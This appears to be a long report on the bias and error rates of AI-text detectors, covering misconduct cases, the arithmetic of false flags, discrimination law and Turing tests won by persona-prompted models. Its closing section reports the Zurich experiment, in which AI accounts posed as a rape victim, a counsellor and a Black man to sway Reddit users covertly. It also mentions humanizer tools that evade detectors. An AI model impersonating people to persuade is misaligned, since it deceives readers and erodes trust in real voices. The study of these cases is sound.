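The writers accused in this year's prize disputes were all nonwhite, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). They include Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist who denied using AI. The Prix Goncourt, the best-known French literary award, investigated and dropped his novel from its longlist in September. In Peru, the prize-winning novelist David Silva Rojas was similarly accused after El País reported that the AI detector Pangram had scored his book 99% AI-generated (Tipismana Urbano, *The Part About the Machines*, 2026). NPR's description is hard to confirm for DeMicoli, the Maltese winner, because coverage of him gives his nationality but not his race.

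Wakatama told NPR that the accusations were racist and that people were using a new tool to police Black writers' intelligence, as they had long done. The Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and literary events, also said the scandals target Black authors. The Atlantic answered that one of the most accurate detectors had rated one winner almost entirely AI and all 25 earlier winners entirely human, and that the public had an interest in knowing this.

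This reply defends the detector well, since those 25 were African writers too, but it is a weaker defence of the decision to scan an African prize. The Atlantic's editor checked Kundizeza's story because other stories had already caused scandals, and one of the biggest was about a Trinidadian writer. Nazir's story attracted attention because readers found the prose odd, and the other Commonwealth winners came under suspicion because of him. Each accusation made it more likely that someone would check a similar prize.

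The choice of which stories to scan can produce unequal accusations even if a detector has the same error rate for every group. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of stories, whoever wrote them, and journalists scan 300 by nonwhite authors and 50 by white authors. They should expect six false accusations against nonwhite authors and one against a white author. The Caine Prize is for African writers, and four of the Commonwealth prize's five regions either lie outside the main literary markets of Europe and North America or include many nonwhite writers, so most of the winners who could be accused are nonwhite.

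Some of the authors suspected this year were not prizewinners from the global South. In March, Vara wrote about Kate Gilgan, whose New York Times column readers suspected of containing AI text. Gilgan acknowledged using at least five AI products as a kind of collaborative editor. Hachette cancelled the US edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl*, whose author said an editor she hired had used AI. Including such cases would give a fuller picture of who is accused, but it would not show how many authors from each group had been checked.

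Existing tests of detectors provide little evidence about these cases. NPR notes that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English, but those studies mainly used learners' essays and similar texts. Their results may not apply to Nazir, who comes from an English-speaking country, or to Kundizeza, who writes polished literary prose. The published tests on dialect have not included a commercial detector. A fairer comparison would run the same version of Pangram on recent winners of British and American story prizes and publish every result. If it flagged a similar share of those stories, the pattern of accusations would be due more to whose stories people had checked than to how the detector handles African and Caribbean writing.

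## University misconduct cases and the rules for using detectors

A large university may run tens of thousands of papers a year through a detector, while the prize committees had a handful of stories to investigate. A university can also suspend or expel students it doesn't believe. Students who are non-native speakers have challenged several such decisions in court or before an ombudsman.

### Thierry Rignol and Yale

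Rignol, a French entrepreneur living in Texas, paid $208,500 in tuition for Yale's executive MBA. In spring 2024 he took a four-hour final exam, which students wrote on computers and timed themselves. The rules allowed books but not the internet or AI. Of the 72 exams, a teaching assistant flagged only Rignol's, partly because it was so long.

eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) lists the reasons one of the professors then gave. GPTZero rated several answers as probably AI, and one answer overlapped substantially with what ChatGPT produced for the same question. Rignol had done relatively poorly on question 5, where AI tools were least useful. The teaching team also doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but did not test this.

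Most of this evidence is hard to weigh without comparing Rignol's exam with others. Every student does relatively badly on some question, and answers written from the same course materials will overlap with each other and perhaps with a chatbot's. Yale could have run the 71 other exams on the same questions through GPTZero and compared them with ChatGPT's answers to see how unusual Rignol's was, but eDiscovery Today mentions no such check. Rignol blames GPTZero's bias against non-native writers. The company's own test suggests that it had removed most of that bias on the TOEFL essays by October 2023, but this is weak evidence about long business answers by a French executive.

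In August 2024 Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Word file behind the exam PDF he had submitted. At a hearing on 8 November, he explained that he had no Word file because he had written the exam in Apple's Pages, and he sent the Pages file an hour after the committee asked for it. The committee also wanted to examine his laptop, and he suggested doing so the following week. On the evening of the hearing, the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming", and Yale suspended him for a year. Later that month Yale decided he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

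Yale therefore suspended him for how he had handled a request for a file, before any finding about AI. A judge later asked why a cooperative professional would not have answered the emails by saying that he used Pages. Yale could also have asked which program he used.

Rignol sued in February 2025. Among other claims, he alleged that Yale had discriminated against him as a native of France (Government Technology, *Yale Student Suing Over Accusation of Improper AI Use*). A federal judge refused to let him return and graduate with his class (Poets&Quants for Execs, *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*). In November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the case had 125 docket entries and was still far from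 trial. No court has decided whether Rignol used AI or whether GPTZero's result was wrong.

### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

Yang, a Chinese doctoral student in health economics, already had a doctorate in economics from Utah State University. On 5 August 2024 he took a written preliminary exam that allowed class materials but no AI. All four graders became suspicious. One put the exam questions into an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang denied using AI in a 35-page reply. He chose a formal hearing rather than accept expulsion.

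The panel voted five to zero against him on 15 November, according to the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025), and ordered his expulsion. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel saw an AI-probability score but did not rely on it. Instead, the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

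The irrelevant sources are probably better evidence than the graders' impressions because anyone can check them, though a student in a hurry may also cite irrelevant sources. Nobody seems to have measured how often these graders mistake human writing for a machine's. In the tests described earlier, even teachers who beat chance made many mistakes. Mikros notes that US federal courts consider whether an expert's method has been tested and has a known error rate. University panels don't have to consider either question when they rely on a detector or a professor's judgment.

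An earlier incident may have counted against Yang too. According to TechSpot, his professors say homework he submitted the year before contained the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". Yang says he used AI only to check his English. The university gave him a warning. If the words were an instruction to a chatbot, whoever wrote them expected a non-native style to pass as human, but detectors at the time often flagged non-native writing as AI-generated.

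Yang has lost most of his challenges. A federal court dismissed one suit on 31 October 2025, finding that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he may be able to bring the claims again, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported it. Under that standard, judges decide whether a panel could reasonably have reached its conclusion, not who wrote the exam. Some of his other suits were still open that month. He had also filed a complaint of national-origin discrimination with the state's human rights department, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

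### Two complaints to the English and Welsh ombudsman

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints by students in England and Wales. In July 2025 it published a case in which Turnitin's detector had flagged an international student's assignment. The panel said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript shows the student admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language.

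The OIA partly upheld a student's complaint in a case described in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). The university had not explained what convinced the panel, had not looked at notes and drafts as its own rules required, and had not considered whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. But the OIA accepted the finding that the student had received more help from a tutor than the proofreading rules allowed.

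In another case, an international student did badly in an oral exam, or viva, about flagged coursework and received a mark of zero. The student said that they had written the work a long time before, and that they had used the writing assistant Grammarly, believing the rules allowed it for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld the complaint in full because the university had not shown the student any of its evidence beforehand and had asked only about the subject, not about how the student did the work.

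In both cases the OIA told the university to reconsider, but did not settle whether the students had used AI. A fair procedure makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't make weak evidence more reliable.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose that a group of native writers and a group of non-native writers each hand in 1,000 essays, and that a machine wrote 100 of each group's essays. A detector correctly flags 90 of the 100 machine-written essays in each group. Its false positive rate is 1% for native writers and 5% for non-native writers.

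| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| All flags | 99 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 33% |

The same flag is much weaker evidence against a non-native writer, but it may still be enough for a finding of misconduct, because many panels, including those in England and Wales, decide on the balance of probabilities. A flagged essay by a non-native writer is 67% likely to be machine-written, so a panel could follow this standard, find against every such student, and punish an honest person in a third of cases. If the other numbers stay the same, a flag alone meets the standard as long as the false positive rate is below 10%.

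The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much cheating there is. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that in HEPI's surveys of British undergraduates, the share who said they put AI-generated text directly into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were the shares of machine-written essays, the same detector would have been wrong in 64% of its flags against non-native writers in 2024 and 29% in 2026.

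In this example, an honest non-native writer would be five times as likely as an honest native writer to face an accusation, even if, as a university might argue, non-native students used AI more. Greater use would make a flag against a non-native writer more reliable, but about 36% of non-native writers' essays would have to be machine-written for it to be as reliable as a flag against a native writer.

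Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags when a university checks many papers. Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year and calculated that the company's stated false-positive rate of 1% implied around 750 false flags. The rate applies only to human-written papers, so if a tenth had been machine-written, the number would be 675. The university switched the detector off in 2023. Do also cites a study of 160 student assignments that found no false positives, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, which would mean more than 1,400 false flags in 75,000 papers.

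### Capping the false positive rate

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will accept, and then compare how much machine text each detector misses.

The test used 1,992 human texts from before 2020. About half were extracts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models each wrote a matching set. The only open detector in the test, OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human texts, depending on the genre, even with thresholds chosen to suit it. The table shows the share of machine text that each detector missed, as a range across the four models.

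| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.7% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can keep wrongly flagged human texts under the stricter cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human texts, about 14 where the cap allows about ten, at every threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With so few errors, GPTZero could have come in under the cap on another sample of the same size.

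The test did not measure non-native writing separately, and student essays were not among its six genres. A cap on the average false positive rate also does not prevent a much higher rate in a small group. If a tenth of the writers had a rate of 5% and everyone else had a rate of zero, the average would be 0.5%.

A university could run its own test of a detector on work that students submitted before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used old application essays for this and found a higher false positive rate per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. Such archives can be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags people, but not how much machine text it misses, since nobody knows which newer essays are machine-written.

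*Who Writes What* compares detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. That rate is reasonable for research, but as a disciplinary rule it would allow 45 false flags for every 900 honest essays. The same threshold may also produce a different rate on other texts, so a university would have to retest it whenever its courses or its detector change.

### One threshold or two

A university could set a separate threshold for each group so that both have a false positive rate of 1%. This table shows the trade-off, assuming that the scores in the earlier example follow bell curves of equal width and that machine-written essays score the same whoever submits them. The second row uses a separate threshold for each group, and the third applies the non-native writers' stricter threshold to everyone.

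| Rule | Machine-written essays caught, of 200 | Honest native writers flagged, of 900 | Honest non-native writers flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 180 | 9 | 45 |
| Separate thresholds | 163 | 9 | 9 |
| Stricter threshold for all | 145 | 1 | 9 |

Separate thresholds protect honest non-native writers with little loss in detection, but they require the university to label each student. It would have to decide whether someone from Lagos who has spoken English since childhood counts as non-native, and the students it left out could complain of unequal treatment. A stricter threshold for everyone avoids the labels and cuts false flags from 54 to 10, but 35 more machine-written essays go undetected. I think the stricter threshold is better where a flag can lead to discipline, though a university would need its own data to know how many more machine-written essays it would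 miss.

### When students may use AI to correct their English

The arithmetic treats every essay as either human-written or machine-written, but many students write a draft and have software polish it. HEPI cites research in which international students in the UK said they used AI mainly to overcome language barriers and meet the expected standard of writing. If the rules allow this kind of polishing, a flag on a polished essay is a false accusation even when the detector has correctly identified AI use.

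Detectors often fail to distinguish light AI editing from AI writing. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a small language model made extremely minor edits to human texts, and Pangram then flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would let students use tools such as Grammarly safely. These results make that doubtful, because a cap set using unedited human writing doesn't limit how often detectors flag edited writing.

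*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found the same problem in reviews of scientific papers. Under a rule that allowed only polishing, every detector tested would have flagged too many reviewers who obeyed. A total ban would also be hard to enforce evenly, because Pangram labelled as human 74.7% of the human-written reviews that AI had polished, while GPTZero did so for 10.5%. A student's chance of being accused could therefore depend more on which detector the university bought than on what the student did.

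### The case for detection

Students who write their own essays lose out when others submit a chatbot's work and get better marks. Many of them are non-native writers who spend days on an essay that a classmate generates in a minute. Kirichenko considers missing a machine-written text a minor harm compared with a false accusation. That is true of a single essay, but if cheating becomes normal, honest students are at a disadvantage in every course, and employers have less reason to trust the degree.

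Detectors also have an advantage over a lecturer's intuition, because a university can measure a detector's errors and change its threshold. Lecturers who no longer have a detector will still suspect some students, and the experiments with names and photos suggest they may not suspect everyone equally.

These arguments apply only to a detector that catches people who try to evade it. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. If humanizers can defeat a detector, a student who pays for a humanizer may escape detection while an honest student with a plain style is wrongly flagged.

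### Switching off, asking questions and asking for drafts

Several universities have followed Vanderbilt, including UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026, according to HEPI. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, after a year in which it accused about 6,000 students of misconduct, most often for AI use. The university called those figures substantially overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025).

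That quarter isn't the detector's false positive rate, because the university may have dismissed some cases for lack of proof and upheld others against honest students. Switching a detector off ends its false positives but leaves staff with their own impressions, which the Minnesota panel relied on.

Many universities still use detectors but say that a score is only grounds for starting an inquiry. Do recommends this approach, and the OIA's *Casework note* likewise tells universities to weigh a score against other evidence. It also says they must prove their case, show the student the detector's report, and consider whether assumptions about AI are biased against someone's writing style.

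A conversation is a mild response to a suspicion if it's short and the student can answer the question. A student at the University of Melbourne told the student union, UMSU, that the only question at their hearing was whether they could think why their writing might have been flagged as AI-generated. Few students could answer that, since they don't know how the detector works. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

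A nursing student at Australian Catholic University waited six months for a decision. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. In the earlier example, 45 honest non-native writers would face an inquiry for every nine native writers, even if the university cleared all of them. White and Curtis (2026), in *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, recommend shorter investigations and better access to counsellors, and note that international students are less likely to seek psychological help.

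Asking for drafts gives students a way to defend themselves, but it can turn into a demand that they prove their innocence. According to Futurism, staff at Australian Catholic University asked for students' notes and entire internet search histories. Someone who thinks in Mandarin and drafts in English may have notes that the panel can't read, and a history full of translation sites, which may look suspicious even if the rules permit their use. As Rignol's case shows, a slow or confused response to the request can also become an offence in itself. When setting an essay, a university could avoid some of these problems by telling students which records to keep.

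### Supervised assessment

White and Curtis prefer assessments that leave little opportunity to use AI, such as supervised exams and in-class presentations. Such assessments reduce the need to judge how human a text sounds. A supervised room with locked-down computers would have prevented most of the dispute at Yale.

Timed exams and vivas change what a university measures. A non-native student who writes a good essay in two weeks may write a poor one in three hours, and a viva favours fluent speakers. Extra time or a dictionary would help, as would marking the content separately from the language. Students with anxiety or some disabilities may need other arrangements.

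Much of the extra work falls on staff. Charles Knight, replying to HEPI's article, said that universities avoid replacing the take-home essay because the alternatives are expensive. A 15-minute viva for each of 400 students takes 100 hours of an examiner's time, before any marking. A compromise that takes less staff time is to keep take-home essays for practice and feedback, and to base most of the grade on a few supervised pieces of work.

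### Discrimination law and AI rules

Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. A detector's higher false positive rate for non-native writers doesn't show intent, so a student who proves that disparity could still lose.

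The US Education Department can investigate schools itself. In November 2024 its Office for Civil Rights published guidance, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In one example, a school's detector often misjudged non-native speakers of English, which the office said could be a reason to open an investigation. The guidance is unlikely to help an accused student much at present, because it did not create new law and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended unequal effects.

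US students have done better by challenging the procedure. The Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* reports that in January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear Orion Newby's record, calling the university's finding of AI use "without valid basis and devoid of reason". *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), compiled by GradPilot, a company that helps students with essays, says that Newby is autistic and that Turnitin scored his essay as 100% AI, while two other tools classified it as human-written. None of the six American suits it lists has produced a ruling that a detector is unlawful. One of them, filed in May 2026 against a Californian school district, makes a Title VI claim over a Turnitin score and could lead a court to decide the question.

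GradPilot also reports that in August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company Workado from making unsupported claims about a detector. Workado had advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but it was right about 53% of the time. Such enforcement could indirectly help non-native students by making sellers more careful about the accuracy they promise to universities.

A university can break British law without intending to discriminate. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people of a particular nationality or ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the institution can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting academic standards is surely a legitimate aim, so a case would probably depend on the size of the disadvantage and on whether the university could have used a fairer method, such as a stricter threshold for flagging text.

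The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used in education to decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Using a detector on exam answers seems to fit the last of these. Using one on a take-home essay is less clear, because the essay may not legally count as a "test".

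The classification matters because sellers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, tell customers how well the system works for particular groups. Universities would then receive false positive rates for non-native writers, which they now have to measure themselves. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. Students accused now may be unable to rely on them.

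## Machines that pass as particular people

Judges in Turing tests have mistaken people for machines since the first Loebner Prize contest, an early public Turing test held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. These judges can question the writer directly and follow up on any answer, which ought to make mistakes less likely than when a misconduct panel questions a student about an existing text.

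In a restricted Turing test, ten judges recruited through a newspaper advertisement typed for about seven minutes with each of eight partners, six programs and two people. Each partner would discuss only one subject. Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, discussed Shakespeare. Shieber (1994), who was a referee that day, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that three judges took her for a computer. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two judges who made this kind of mistake. At least one judge thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. The judges called the programs human in eight of 60 verdicts (13%).

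Faulty equipment had cut the number of human participants from four to two, and the judges knew that at least two of their partners were people. A judge who judged Clay to be a machine could therefore follow the instructions only by judging a program to be human.

The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, convinced five of the ten judges. Its subject was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical answers could pass as whimsy. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, because they expected paranoid patients to give evasive and disconnected answers. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that the 1998 Loebner winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. All three programs posed as someone who would be expected to show the same faults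 they did.

Clay's experience has turned out to be common. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses transcripts from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park in which judges took hidden humans for machines, an error it calls the confederate effect. Interrogators in larger experiments, who chatted with one partner at a time, judged real people to be human in 66% of games in Jones and Bergen (2023), *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, and in 67% in Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. This error rate of about a third may be partly due to interrogators expecting most of their partners to be machines. Hearing a voice does not seem to help much. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people correctly classified only 70% of the conversations between two humans.

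### Eugene Goostman's age and nationality

In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, according to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). They had set the pass mark at more than 30%, so one fewer judge would have meant failure. The 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction about how well computers would do by 2000. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that other experts disputed the announcement.

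Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's makers, said that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. His nationality also excused his mistakes in English, according to WordDisk's *Eugene Goostman*. Critics quoted in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) complained that the character masked odd replies. Clay, by contrast, knew more than her judges expected of a person, and her answers came with no backstory, such as being a Shakespeare scholar, to explain her knowledge.

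Goostman's supposed nationality gave judges a reason to excuse its errors, whereas the detectors in the 2023 Stanford test treated learners' plain vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. Part of the difference is that a judge who believed he was chatting with a Ukrainian teenager could compare the English with that of other foreign teenagers, while the detectors applied the same standard to everyone.

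A foreign identity does not always make a writer seem human, though. In the experiments with freelancers' profiles, American readers suspected East Asian writers more often than white ones. One likely reason is that machines now write better English. In 2014 people expected a program to write badly, but they could attribute a boy's mistakes to his being foreign. By 2024 they expected a program to write polished English, and might assume that a foreigner had used one for help. No contest seems to have included real Ukrainian 13-year-olds, so we don't know how often the judges would have mistaken them for machines.

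### GPT-4.5 as a young introvert

The most thorough test of recent models is Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Unlike the two earlier studies, it followed Turing's design, with both a person and a machine in every game. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21) at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers (average age 39) from Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

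Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes before choosing. Half of the 1,023 games contained eight messages or fewer. The machine was a language model or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

Some models received an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

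| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. In every win, an interrogator judged a real person to be the machine, so the persona doubled that risk for the people who played against the model. Even against ELIZA, people were judged to be the machine 23% of the time. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

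Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's "internal model" of a human, which explains how a machine can seem more human than real people. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

The experiment does not show that this identity was necessary. The researchers picked the persona because it did best among five prompts in a pilot study, and the main experiment compared it only with no persona. The instructions also combined an identity with a manner of writing, so either could have produced the gain. To separate the two, researchers would also need to test other identities, such as a retired farmer or a Nigerian accountant, with interrogators from different backgrounds.

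The students had an advantage over the Prolific workers because their shared background let them ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. They chose the real person more often, but the persona, which made GPT-4.5 resemble a fellow student, still raised its win rate by 42 percentage points among students, compared with 33 among Prolific workers.

### What the interrogators went by

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation.

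Interrogators were more accurate than average when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. This rule works because most people know less than a language model does. But it would have counted against Clay, and anyone else who knows a lot about the subject of the conversation risks being mistaken for a machine.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models and the detector GPTZero on 557 pairs of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human conversation 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. The original interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was right on 89% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy.

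The language models seem to have judged how a person talks by the same standard as the interrogators, while GPTZero relied on something the persona left unchanged. GPTZero is still not safe to use for judging people, because it was right only 77% of the time when it classified conversations one at a time, and it identified the right conversation in only 59% of pairs in the games with ELIZA. Hager and colleagues also list the lack of diverse personas as a limitation of the benchmark.

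### Longer conversations and a contrary result

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) concluded that GPT-4 did not pass when participants could question it for as long as they liked. Only one participant mistook it for the human. Temtsin suggests that time limits explain why models passed earlier tests, since participants in this study needed more than five minutes to decide.

Jones and Bergen tested this explanation with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific workers. Interrogators picked GPT-5 with the same persona as the human 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models still passed, but Llama's rate was down from 65% in the short games, and GPT-5, though the stronger model, did worse than GPT-4.5 had. Extra time may help interrogators somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain all of Temtsin's result, because the two teams also used different models and instructions,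 and GPT-4o without a persona did badly in San Diego even in five minutes.

### A Turing test in Finnish

Most of these interrogators were Americans judging English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finland, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. They preregistered this prediction and ran the test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. The model generated its own persona, a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35.

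Of 36 judges, 17 chose the real person, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with so few games, a model can pass even if judges have some ability to tell the two apart. The margin of error allows a true accuracy of up to about two-thirds.

The judges gave a verdict and an explanation after every question, 178 times in all. In 23 cases they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. If the cue were useless and the verdicts independent, a result this bad among the 17 decided verdicts would occur about once in 850 tries. The judges had found a real difference between the two writers but mistook which one was the person, because the machine was often the one writing colloquially.

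In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One partner recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other gave vaguer advice with a missing comma and a spoken form similar to "gonna". Because of this style, the judge mistook the second partner, a machine, for the human.

Questions about a partner's memories, tastes and experiences produced somewhat more right answers than wrong ones. Similarly, in an earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, a language model used climbing slang easily but could not talk convincingly about fear. Newer models may be able to do that too, so talking about fear is not a dependable test either.

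Researchers in Finland had previously used such games to study people. Second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in the country, found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority, and language was generally the best clue for spotting a human imitator. ChatGPT has now passed as an ordinary Finn in conversation, but the comparison is loose because judges in the earlier games were looking for an outsider, not a machine.

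### Why the two errors go together

The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language wrongly accepted a machine that wrote casually as human and rejected a person who did not. An example with invented numbers shows what happens as more machines adopt the expected style. Suppose a judge talks to 100 people and 100 machines and calls everyone who writes formally a machine. Seventy of the people write casually and 30 formally, perhaps because those 30 learned the language in a classroom. Machines without a persona write formally.

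| Machines with a casual persona | Machines caught | People called machines | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

The judge's rule is useful at first, though harsh on the 30 people. Once every machine has the persona, a judge who follows the rule catches no machines and accuses only the formal writers. He may not notice, because he still finds people to accuse and seldom learns whether he was right.

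Accepting formal writers as human would clear those 30 people. It would also let through all 100 machines in the first row, but no additional machines in the last row. A narrow idea of human writing is therefore hardest to defend where impersonators know what it is. A broader idea would be fairer but wouldn't expose the impersonators, so the judge would need other evidence, such as a way to confirm who is writing.

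Real judges use several cues, so their errors won't match the table exactly. But in the audit by Basu and colleagues, the detector E5 came close to the last row. It flagged real tweets in African American English as machine-written far more often than it flagged chatbots' imitations of them.

### Imitations of African American English

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to rate short passages in African American English. Each passage began with real words from an interview or a tweet and ended with either the speaker's own continuation or one by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The raters did not know which kind of ending they were reading.

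The raters found the models' continuations about as authentic as the transcripts of real speech, and did not consider them mocking or offensive. This is good evidence that models could already produce short stretches of the dialect that its speakers accept, at least when the instructions included several real examples. But the raters judged whether a passage sounded like something a Black American would say, not whether a machine had written it, so this was not a Turing test. A few sentences also give a speaker much less to judge by than a long conversation about family or home.

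In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, many preferred standard English from chatbots in formal settings and wanted to decide when a model used the dialect. A speaker can therefore find an imitation accurate and still object to its use in some settings.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An impersonator can also claim an identity without imitating anyone's dialect. In an experiment that came to light in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to see whether a language model could be as persuasive as a person, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The forum's members did not know they were taking part.

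404 Media reported that the accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second language model first guessed the other person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

Members seem to have learned of the experiment from an announcement by the forum's moderators rather than by recognising the accounts as machines. This is weak evidence about how human the comments seemed, because members had come to discuss opinions and had no particular reason to look for a machine, whereas interrogators in a Turing test know that one partner is a machine. Some members may also have had doubts without voicing them.

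The invented identities may also have discouraged questions. Goostman's age gave judges a reason to excuse his ignorance. When a person says she has been raped, readers may avoid asking for proof because doing so would be cruel if she were telling the truth. An identity can also make an argument more persuasive. Criticism of Black Lives Matter may persuade some readers more if they think a Black man wrote it, and few of them could check. If such impersonation becomes common, readers will start to doubt real survivors and Black conservatives.

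The university said the results would not be published, so it is unknown whether the identities made the comments more persuasive. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university also said it was investigating. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the accounts the moderators listed were suspended.

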